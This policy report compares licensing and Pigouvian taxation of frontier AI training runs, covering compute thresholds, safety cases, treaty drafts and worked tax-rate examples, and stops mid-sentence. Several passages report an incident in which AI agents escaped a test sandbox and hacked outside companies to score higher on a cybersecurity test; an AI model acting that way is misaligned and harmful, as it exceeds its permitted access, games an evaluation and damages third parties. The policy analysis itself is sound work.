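# Licensing or taxing the training of frontier AI models: a comparison of two instruments

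## The problem and the two instruments

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and in 2026 some of their leaders began to argue publicly that progress should slow down. A government can influence when more capable models appear, and who builds them, in two broad ways. It can prohibit large training runs by anyone without a license, or it can leave developers free to train and tax them for doing so. Licenses and taxes are old tools in other fields, such as nuclear power and carbon emissions, and economists have long debated which instrument suits which kind of problem. As of December 2026, the United States neither licenses nor taxes the training of AI models.

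### How developers build a frontier model

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, splits the work into three stages. First, a developer buys or rents thousands of specialised chips and links them in a data centre. Second, the developer trains the model, which starts as random numbers. Over weeks or months, the chips adjust these numbers using an enormous quantity of data, until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. Third, the developer sells access to the finished model, publishes it for anyone to download, or uses it inside the company, more and more often to work on its successor.

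A rule could apply at any of these stages. Models mostly do harm once people use them, which favours the last stage, but some harms can arise earlier. Smith points out that a rival state can steal a model from a badly secured data centre before its developer has released anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its own AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A rule about sales to customers would not have covered this internal test.

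Training is also the stage with a quantity that an outsider can count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model, and it follows from plain facts about the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the run achieves 40 percent of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run uses

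100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An inspector can check the figure against the model's size and the amount of training data. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 60 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If this estimate differs greatly from the original figure, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

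No such sum exists for the other ingredients, such as researchers' skill or a clever new method, which may be in a few people's heads. Chips are physical objects that reach developers through a narrow supply chain. In July 2026 The Economist listed its choke points as chipmaking in Taiwan, the equipment firm ASML in the Netherlands, and memory in South Korea. The money required narrows the field further. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and the magazine did not consider a challenger who spends much less credible. So there are few developers to watch, and they need many chips.

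For these reasons, many proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The threshold is a rough proxy for capability, which is what governments care about, because better methods can produce more capability from the same amount of compute.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

The developer of a frontier model collects the profit from it, but if the model causes a catastrophe, most of the loss falls on people who never bought it, worked on it or agreed to it. Economists call this a negative externality, and the case for either instrument starts from it.

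A hypothetical example shows how bankruptcy distorts the decision to train. Suppose a developer expects $10 billion in profit from a training run that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $20 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion. But no company can pay $20 trillion. If the developer is worth $500 billion, bankruptcy limits its loss to that amount, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. The developer therefore expects to gain $9.5 billion from a run that has an expected net loss of $10 billion when everyone's losses are counted.

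Lawsuits after the event cannot close a gap of that size, because the money to pay the victims does not exist. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants courts to keep holding AI companies liable but rejects the idea that liability is enough by itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability "cannot do the job on its own", though he severely criticizes much else in Amodei's position.

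The example left out the benefits of training that the developer doesn't capture. Customers often get more from a model than they pay for it. If this model's users would gain $15 billion beyond the price, the same run would have a net benefit of $5 billion, and a wise planner would allow it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, every month of delay also harms people. Nobody knows the chance of disaster either, which the example put at one in a thousand. Much of the disagreement over instruments is about what a regulator should do when it doesn't know that probability.

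### Capability control, and four ways to get it

Capability control means limiting when, and by whom, models above a given capability are built. (An older use of the phrase in AI safety refers to a different subject, confining or hobbling a finished system.) "Pacing", which became the main term in the public debate in 2026, covers the "when". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a jurisdiction.

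A training licence is permission that a developer must hold before it starts a training run above a set threshold. Similarly, a company in the United States may not build or operate a nuclear reactor without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The regulator can refuse a licence or attach conditions, and Smith's list of conditions for AI includes secure facilities and repeated tests for dangerous abilities during training. Smith notes that a regime might issue one licence for the whole process or a separate one for each stage, in which case Microsoft would need approval for a data centre, and OpenAI would need approval first to train a model there and then to release it.

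A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, equals the marginal external damage of an activity, which is the harm that one more unit of it does to others. Sweden has taxed fuels according to their carbon content since 1991. In the invented case above, $19.5 billion of the expected harm falls on outsiders. A tax of that amount would turn the developer's gain of $9.5 billion into a loss of $10 billion, and the developer would drop the run without an official ordering it to. A second developer with the same risk and an expected profit of $30 billion would pay the tax and train. Whether that outcome is good depends on how much one trusts the estimate of harm used to set the tax.

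A cap limits the total amount of an activity, as when fisheries authorities fix the tonnage of cod that a whole fleet may land in a season. A tradable permit is a right to use a set amount under such a cap, and its holder may sell it. The European Union has run such a market for carbon emissions since 2005, in which power stations and factories must surrender one allowance for each tonne they emit. Applied to AI, a cap would limit the compute that all developers together may use for training, and permits would let them bargain over who uses it.

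With a tax, the government sets the price of training but doesn't know in advance how much will take place. With a cap, it sets the amount of training, and the price of a permit varies. A pure licence fixes neither, because the regulator judges each applicant on safety, but a regulator that issues only three licences a year has in effect set a cap.

Some proposals fit none of these categories. Lifland and colleagues suggest telling companies how to divide the chips they already have, with perhaps 70 percent for serving outside customers and 25 percent for safety work whose code and results they must publish. The other 5 percent would cover everything else, including most research compute, the computing power a developer spends on building better models rather than serving customers. They also describe a limit on risk itself, such as less than 1 percent existential risk per month. They consider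 this the ideal if outside assessors could estimate the risk competently, but rank it last in readiness.

### Where the two ideas come from

The British economist Arthur Pigou set out the reasoning behind the corrective tax in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). His examples included factory smoke, which costs the neighbours money and the factory nothing, and sparks from railway engines that damage the woods along the line. He proposed that the state tax such activities until the private cost matched the cost to society. Tradable permits came later, when the Canadian economist John Dales proposed a market in pollution rights in 1968.

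In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability, with the power to take a licence away. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for legislation that included licences for advanced models. Smith favoured licensing but thought that a weak or technically ignorant agency would leave dangerous gaps open, and that an overgrown one would lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies. The 2023 framework did not become law. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the same two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill in September 2026.

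Taxing AI became a separate subject of policy debate in 2026, and in October Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026) discussed the proposals then under consideration. People want such taxes for different reasons, only one of which is Pigou's. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's proposals, which would tie data centres' tax benefits to their energy and water efficiency and use money from the industry to retrain workers. Neither measure is meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A token tax falls on the sale of a finished model's text or other output, so it raises money from use and affects a training run only indirectly.

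### The pacing debate of 2026

The question became urgent between July and September 2026. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. Amodei went further in September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach anyone much about their dangers. Since then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce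 the risk. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The accord is voluntary and names no common auditor, and none of the four layers limits how much compute a company may use for training.

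Responding to Amodei's plan, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but observed that Amodei's own company was winning the race and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. By the end of November Amodei had moved some way towards his critics. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined principles for a federal law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail. Regulators could block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The developer of a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next one, except for safety work. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute and would have a qualified agency set them, but he proposes no values. His proposal is close to a training licence with a different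 trigger. Anthropic's own voluntary waiting period is 14 days, which Amodei admits is far shorter than what he wants from the law. The difference gives a fair idea of how much a company will do alone while its rivals keep going. Within hours, OpenAI published a rival plan based on standards that the companies would agree among themselves, with no specific role for government.

Members of Congress have proposed stricter measures. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from June 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, Cappelletti (2026) reports in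 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress under a Republican president, so its prospects are poor. All of these measures work by permission or prohibition, and none puts a price on training.

### Grounds for comparison

Whether that preference for permission is sound depends on several things. One is economic efficiency, or how much useful work each instrument sacrifices for a given reduction in risk. Another is the race between developers. A company that fears a rival will finish first may pay a tax that would otherwise have deterred it, and a licence may slow all the rivals or only protect the leader. A third is how well each instrument can target dangerous capability without affecting ordinary computing, since both need something measurable to act on.

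To enforce either instrument, a government has to work out who would cheat, how, and what it would take to catch them. A developer may also move its training to a country without the rule (leakage). To prevent this, states would have to agree on common terms and find ways to check one another's compliance (verification). They may find it easier to agree on a list of forbidden training runs than on a tax rate, or the reverse. The instruments also differ in who receives the money. Tax revenue goes to the treasury, but if the government gives away a scarce licence, the holder earns a scarcity rent, which is the profit from having a permission others cannot get.

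## How a licence to train would work

No country appears to require a licence to train an AI model, so the procedure exists only in proposals. Most draw on the rules for industries that already need permission for dangerous work, such as nuclear power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a government could build up to licensing in stages, starting with only a duty to notify it of large training runs.

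### From application to release

The developer first estimates how much training compute the planned run will use. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer can start without a licence. Belfield uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and expects governments to raise it over time, so that it applies only to the few companies at the frontier, each of which does such a run once or twice a year. The earlier example, a 100-day run of about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need a licence.

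The rule also has to define a single training run. Otherwise a developer could stop just below the threshold, then continue training and call it fine-tuning. To prevent this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate, lower limit on any further training of an existing model. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that researchers still disagree about whether this later training should count towards a threshold at all.

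A developer planning a training run above the line would have to apply for a licence. In Belfield's scheme, the application would eventually include a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Regulators already expect safety cases from people who build and operate nuclear plants. In a safety case for an AI model, the developer might address the risk that a terrorist uses the model to design a virus, and argue either that the model won't be able to help or that its safeguards will make it refuse. The developer would then have to address the chance that somebody steals the model and removes the safeguards.

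A regulator has to decide whether to license training before the model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate by capability, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. The first version of the safety case can therefore contain only forecasts of the model's abilities, perhaps based on smaller models, along with the developer's security arrangements and testing plan. The regulator can check the security and the plan before training starts, so its decision rests mostly on the developer and its facilities and only weakly on the model.

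The regulator then approves the run, refuses it, or asks for changes. Belfield says a run should not go ahead if regulators cannot be assured that its risks are low enough. Scher and colleagues add narrower grounds for refusal. Their inspectors would check that the training code uses only methods from an approved list, and a developer could lose permission just for withholding access to its training data.

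MIRI's treaty text exists in two versions, which differ on what happens when the regulator doesn't answer. Under Article IV of the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a training run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend this period any number of times by giving notice. In the version by Scher and colleagues, training may begin only after American and Chinese inspectors on site have both approved it in writing. An overworked agency would therefore delay runs under the second version that it would let through under the first.

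Once training has begun, supervision depends on checkpoints, the copies of the half-trained model that developers save during training. An inspector can test a checkpoint from, say, a third of the way through and compare the result with the forecast in the safety case. If the developer predicted that the model would never be able to break into computer networks, and it already can, the argument for the run has failed. Both versions of the MIRI text let the international body request checkpoints and order a pause to a run, or to a whole class of runs, when it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. A pause delays the run, but the developer can resume from the last checkpoint.

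Release requires a separate decision after training. Independent evaluators test the finished model, and the regulator can authorise its release or require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. In Belfield's scheme, a model below the compute threshold needs no application but is still tested before release. US senators have considered a control at this stage. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

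### The burden of proof

Safety tests for AI often give unclear results. An unclear result stops the training run if the developer must prove that the model is safe, but the run continues if the regulator must prove that it's dangerous.

Scholefield and colleagues describe two positions on who bears the burden of proof. The policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, as companies do in other high-risk industries. Ideally a developer would show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can do this yet, and would settle for broader risk assessments. Luca Righetti assumes instead that policymakers will have to show danger. He notes that the usual tests provide better evidence of safety than of danger. A model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help an amateur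 make a weapon, but a model that answers them well may not be able to either. He suggests designing tests whose results would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help.

In nuclear power, the standard of proof is numerical. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for new reactors is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. AI evaluators have no comparable standard, and the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Unclear results will therefore probably be common for some years, and the outcome of many cases will depend solely on who bears the burden of proof. A strict burden on the developer could turn licensing into a ban, even if legislators had not voted for one.

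### Licensing by states or by an international body

When one country refuses a licence, others can still allow the training. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a solution modelled on air safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits each country's oversight of its airlines but does not license the airlines. If a country falls short of the standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar that country's airlines from the United States. For AI, national regulators would license developers, and an International AI Organization would certify the regulators. Certified countries could refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or to import products that incorporate their AI.

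This arrangement helps protect a company's secrets, because only its home regulator needs to deal with it. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to learn nuclear secrets, and governments with leading AI companies would worry about losing AI secrets the same way. Their scheme covers only civilian AI, because they expect military arms control to take much longer.

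Belfield also starts from national regulators but gives the international body more to do. His International AI Agency would set common standards, monitor companies and data centres, and might eventually send its own inspectors. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. He regards the difference between his agency and Trager's body as one of degree.

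MIRI's draft would make the decision on each run international. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that receives reports of planned runs. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need a licence. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in roughly a week and the upper one in two years. The run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 350 times the upper threshold, and even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, exceeds it. The licence would therefore mostly cover models well behind the frontier. One purpose of the licence is to give the technical body early warning if better methods are making small runs more powerful.

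Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty. National AI safety institutes would choose the threshold and examine models above it during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause the project. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian AI, and they think that both the United States and China must join. They do not list prior permission to start among the treaty's provisions, and their wording leaves the burden of proof unsettled. The institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which puts the burden on the developer, but the pause follows only when they determine that it is unacceptable. This leaves unclear what should happen when an institute can't tell whether the risk is acceptable.

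| Proposal | Threshold (training compute) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer needs a licence from its national regulator, and an international body certifies the country |
| Belfield | About 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | The developer notifies its government, and later needs a safety case and approval; an international agency monitors compliance |
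| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing; the technical body can request checkpoints and order a pause |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | Training is illegal unless the technical body grants an exception |
| *Article IV* | The same limits | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, 30 days without a reply count as approval; the agency can request checkpoints and order a pause |
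| Scholefield and colleagues | Set by national AI safety institutes | The institutes audit the model during development, and the state pauses it if the risk is unacceptable |

The thresholds in other international proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000, partly because the proposals have different aims. Belfield wants to burden as few companies as possible, so his threshold rises as the frontier moves. Scher and colleagues want to limit capability, so their threshold may have to fall as methods improve. In an emergency, the director of their technical body could change it immediately, but the change would need the Council's agreement to last beyond 30 days.

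Under certification, a national regulator may go easy on a company that its government regards as a strategic asset, and the international body might not notice until the next audit. A poorly overseen airline can lose its landing rights after one crash, before there are many more, but a catastrophic model may do too much damage for regulators to correct the mistake afterwards. Joint approval of each run avoids this problem, but it lets each rival block the other's projects for reasons unrelated to safety. An American inspector could hold up a run in Shanghai because the model would be useful to China. Certification is therefore much easier for governments that distrust each other to accept, and it's easier to imagine it starting soon.

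### What the law requires now

Existing laws rely on notice and disclosure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, but it can train the model without waiting for an answer. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can run its own evaluation and can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

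California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest must publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law does not require an independent audit or permission to train. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315, which does not require a licence to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

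China comes closer to requiring a permit, but for release rather than training. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the AI can influence public opinion. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would create the first American permit to train. Its Department of Artificial Intelligence would authorise both the development and the deployment of advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that the department's secretary would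 define "advanced" and could revise the definition as the technology changed. At the start of December, it was still unclear what form the new Congress's effort on AI would take, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Why ask before training?

If a licence were required only for release, a developer could still use an unreleased model to help develop its successor. This is a reason to license training, even though a regulator knows little about a model beforehand. Scher and colleagues worry especially about models that can automate AI research, because such models could find methods that need less compute, which would weaken every compute threshold. They also argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train it, which requires more intrusive supervision.

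Theft makes this worse, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Take a model with one trillion parameters. Stored at one byte per parameter, it fills 1,000 gigabytes, and sixteen H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹² in all. Sixteen chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at a tenth of full speed, would produce

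16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 800 tokens per second.

A thief could therefore run a model trained in a 100,000-chip data centre on sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000. That is also the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security. The third would probably stop cybercriminals and disloyal employees, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level. Checking security only at release would be too late if somebody had already copied the model.

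Testing can also do harm. A regulator needs test results before it can decide on release, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. A licence to train would have helped only if its conditions covered the test environment as well as the training run.

A government could instead let training finish and then require permission before any internal use, somewhat like Amodei's proposed waiting period. This would slow the use of a model to build the next one and let officials examine the finished model before deciding. But it would not prevent theft in the meantime, and the developer would still have to test the model somewhere. The regulator would also face pressure to approve the model, since a refusal would shelve something a company had just spent hundreds of millions of dollars making. Requiring permission before training is therefore most useful for security and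 containment, which officials can judge in advance. Checkpoints are a better basis than an application for judging the model's abilities.

### The case against licensing

Licensing gives officials a lot of power over a few companies. A secretary who can decide what counts as "advanced", and whose department can refuse permits, could favour a president's friends or punish his critics. Published grounds for refusal, deadlines and a right of appeal would help. But a regulator that can refuse only on listed grounds may have to approve a run that is dangerous in some new way. *Article IV* shows how hard it is to balance these concerns. It sets a 30-day deadline but lets the agency extend it without limit, and appeals against excessive delay go to the agency's own director or governing council.

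Delay has a price that one can estimate. Suppose 100,000 chips rent for $3 an hour each. Leaving them idle for a 30-day review costs

100,000 × 24 × 30 × $3 = $216 million,

on top of $720 million for the 100-day run itself. A sensible developer would avoid most of that by applying early or by using the chips to serve customers while it waited. Belfield makes a similar point about paperwork: companies already spend a long time planning such runs and assessing their risks. The cost that remains is the delay to the model itself, and to whatever good it would have done. That cost grows if the agency is slow, and Smith suggests that speed may be the most important quality a regulator can have. He also notes that expertise in machine learning sits mostly in companies and universities, with little in the federal government.

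The shortage of expertise leads to the problem of capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Trager and colleagues accept that any standards body will have to draw on knowledge held mainly by a small number of private organisations. Those organisations could write rules that suit themselves and that a newcomer would struggle to meet. They would have a motive to do so, because a scarce licence is valuable to whoever holds it. Belfield replies that only giant companies can afford frontier runs anyway, so compliance adds little to their costs and the rules don't apply to smaller developers. This is a fair point, but it doesn't address the company that most needs protection, which is the one about to cross the threshold for the first time. Trager and colleagues suggest the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, as one model for a governing body. It gives environmental,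 social and economic members equal voting power, so that business can't outvote the rest. A similar arrangement would dilute the AI industry's votes, but the agency would still depend on the industry's expertise.

A regulator will also make plain mistakes. Suppose it receives 100 applications, ten of them dangerous, and refuses eight of the dangerous ones but also nine of the 90 safe ones. More than half of its 17 refusals are then wrong. Suppose also that each run would bring $25 billion in benefits to its developer and users, and that a disaster would cost $20 trillion. The 17 refusals therefore lose $425 billion in benefits. If each dangerous run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, stopping eight of them prevents only $160 billion of expected harm, and the world would be better off without the regulator. If the chance is one in a hundred, stopping them prevents $1.6 trillion, and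 the regulator is well worth having despite its errors. The harm prevented equals the benefits lost when the chance is about one in 380.

Scher and colleagues have the opposite fear, that regulators will approve training runs too often. They think nobody knows how to make a very advanced AI share human values, so regulators can't tell a safe application from an unsafe one and shouldn't try. Their draft therefore bans large runs outright instead of judging them one by one.

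## How a corrective tax on training would work

A legislature that wanted a corrective tax on training would have to choose what to tax, who pays, at what rate and when. No country seems to tax AI training yet. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) mentions a tax on data centres' electricity that Virginia lawmakers have approved, apparently the first of its kind in the United States.

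### What to tax

The most direct corrective tax on training would charge for each operation (FLOP) in a training run. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists the FLOP that each company uses as a possible tax base, along with data-centre electricity and carbon emissions. But a company's total FLOP includes the operations used to answer customers, so a training tax would have to count only those that make or improve a model. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, add that the base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If a new method trains the same model with half the compute, the developer pays half the tax even though the model is just as dangerous.

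A government could tax the chips instead. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) separates a tax on the stock of equipment, such as chips and data centres, from a tax on the flow of computing done with it, a distinction Albrecht adopts in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. A chip tax is fairly simple to collect at the point of manufacture or sale, and would leave a record of who owns the chips. However, the owner pays the same whether the chip is used to train a frontier model or to forecast the weather. PYMNTS reports that the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo objects to compute taxes for this reason, saying that more expensive computing would also slow drug discovery and fraud detection. His objection is weaker against a tax that applies only to very large training runs.

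Electricity is easy to measure because utilities already meter it, but a meter reading doesn't show whether a data centre was training a model or streaming films. That distinction matters less for Senator Ron Wyden's proposed excise tax on data centres, which is meant to help affected communities and workers.

A tax on research spending would cover what a FLOP count misses, such as researchers' salaries and the small experiments that lead to better methods. It would also fall on safety research, and companies have a lot of freedom in what they label as research. Governments generally give companies tax relief for research spending instead. A narrower version would tax only research compute.

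### Taxes on the use of finished models

Many of the AI taxes proposed in 2026 were about jobs. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes the economist Simon Johnson calling a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that automation will create jobs overall and that governments should retrain workers instead.

The token tax comes from the same debate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, would set it as a percentage of the sale price, so a 10 percent tax on $1 worth of tokens raises 10 cents. They want to replace the revenue that governments will lose if AI displaces workers, and to share some of the proceeds with countries that have no AI companies of their own. They would tax only final consumers and exempt businesses, to avoid discouraging investment in AI. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in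 *The future of tax policy*, also distinguish final services from productive investment. A token tax of this design is therefore meant to avoid discouraging the activity that a training tax targets.

Suppose a developer expects to sell $20 billion worth of tokens from a new model, $5 billion of it to final consumers. A 10 percent tax on tokens sold to final consumers raises $0.5 billion, whether the model took 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The developer's expected profit falls by at most that amount, and by less if customers accept higher prices. If the developer only uses the model in-house to develop its successor, it pays no tax.

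Brian Slesinsky has proposed a small tax on each API call (a request from a piece of software to a model) to discourage people from running models in unsupervised loops. Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, answers that a single call carries little risk and usually benefits someone, while the danger comes mainly from training ever larger models. He also thinks the tax would push users towards the most powerful models. Suppose a programmer can do a job with 100 calls to a small model at a tenth of a cent each, or with one call to a frontier model at 20 cents. Without the tax, the small model is cheaper, at 10 cents. A tax of one cent per call would raise the cost to $1.10 for the small model and 21 cents for the frontier model.

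Faivre and Cen suggest taxing use when the harm grows with use, and taxing production when production itself does irreversible harm. By that test, spam from chatbots calls for a tax on use, and the theft of a dangerous model before its release calls for a tax on training or some other control at that stage.

### Who pays

The developer decides whether to train a model, so it is the natural taxpayer. A cloud company that rents out chips could collect the tax through the developer's bill. But a developer with its own data centre doesn't buy computing from anyone, and Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on purchases would encourage large companies to build their own data centres. A tax that included internal use would have to be a fixed sum per unit of computing, because internal use has no sale price to tax by percentage.

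Smaller companies need some protection from the tax. Nearly every company that builds a product on somebody else's model trains that model further, and a tax on all training would discourage this useful work. Taxing only training above a threshold would exempt most of these companies.

Customers may not notice a training tax at first. A token tax adds to the cost of every sale, but a developer pays the whole training tax before the first sale, so the tax does not change which price is most profitable. It affects customers instead by making them wait longer for new models or leaving them fewer companies to choose from.

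### Setting the rate

The right rate is the marginal external damage of training. Suppose a run of 10²⁷ FLOP adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost other people $100 trillion. The expected external cost is

1/10,000 × $100 trillion = $10 billion.

This comes to $10 per 10¹⁸ FLOP when spread evenly over 10²⁷ FLOP. A chip like those in the earlier examples does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and rents for $3, so 10¹⁸ FLOP cost about $2 before tax. The tax makes training compute about six times as expensive and raises the cost of the run from $2.1 billion to $12.1 billion.

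To raise the same amount, a tax on chips would have to be $500,000 per chip, since one chip does about 5 × 10²² operations over four years of constant training. The chip itself costs about $31,000. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, an electricity tax would have to be about $10 per kilowatt-hour, roughly a hundred times what American industry normally pays for power. Either tax would make it ruinously expensive to serve customers with the same equipment. At tolerable rates, chip and electricity taxes would be far too low to match the expected harm in this example.

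The rate depends directly on the estimated chance of disaster, so a tenfold disagreement about the chance is a tenfold disagreement about the tax:

| Chance of a $100 trillion loss | Tax on a run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Rate per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $100 |

A developer that expects a profit of $30 billion before tax would go ahead with the training run at either of the lower rates and cancel it at the highest.

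Disagreements of this size are real. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes as his baseline a 1 percent chance of extinction from AI, over a period of about ten years. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Suppose five developers each do two frontier runs a year for ten years, and the risk is the same for all 100 runs. At 1 percent overall, each run has a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, and the rate is $10. At 10 percent the rate is $100. (The survey's risk need not all fall within ten years, so this comparison is rough.)

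The size of the loss is just as uncertain. Jones values a life at about $10 million, the figure US agencies use for safety rules. At that value, a loss of $100 trillion represents ten million deaths. Counting the deaths of all 340 million Americans would raise the loss to $3.4 quadrillion and the rate from $10 to $340, without including any deaths outside the United States.

A flat rate also assumes that risk grows in proportion to compute. Mowshowitz would prefer a tax that rises faster than the size of the run. Suppose the risk grows with the square of the compute, C, and is still 1 in 10,000 at 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and an expected external cost of $0.1 billion, but its developer would pay $1 billion at the flat rate. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the total of $10 billion is right, but the last 10¹⁸ FLOP add $20 of expected harm and the developer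 pays only $10 for them. The correct tax under this assumption is

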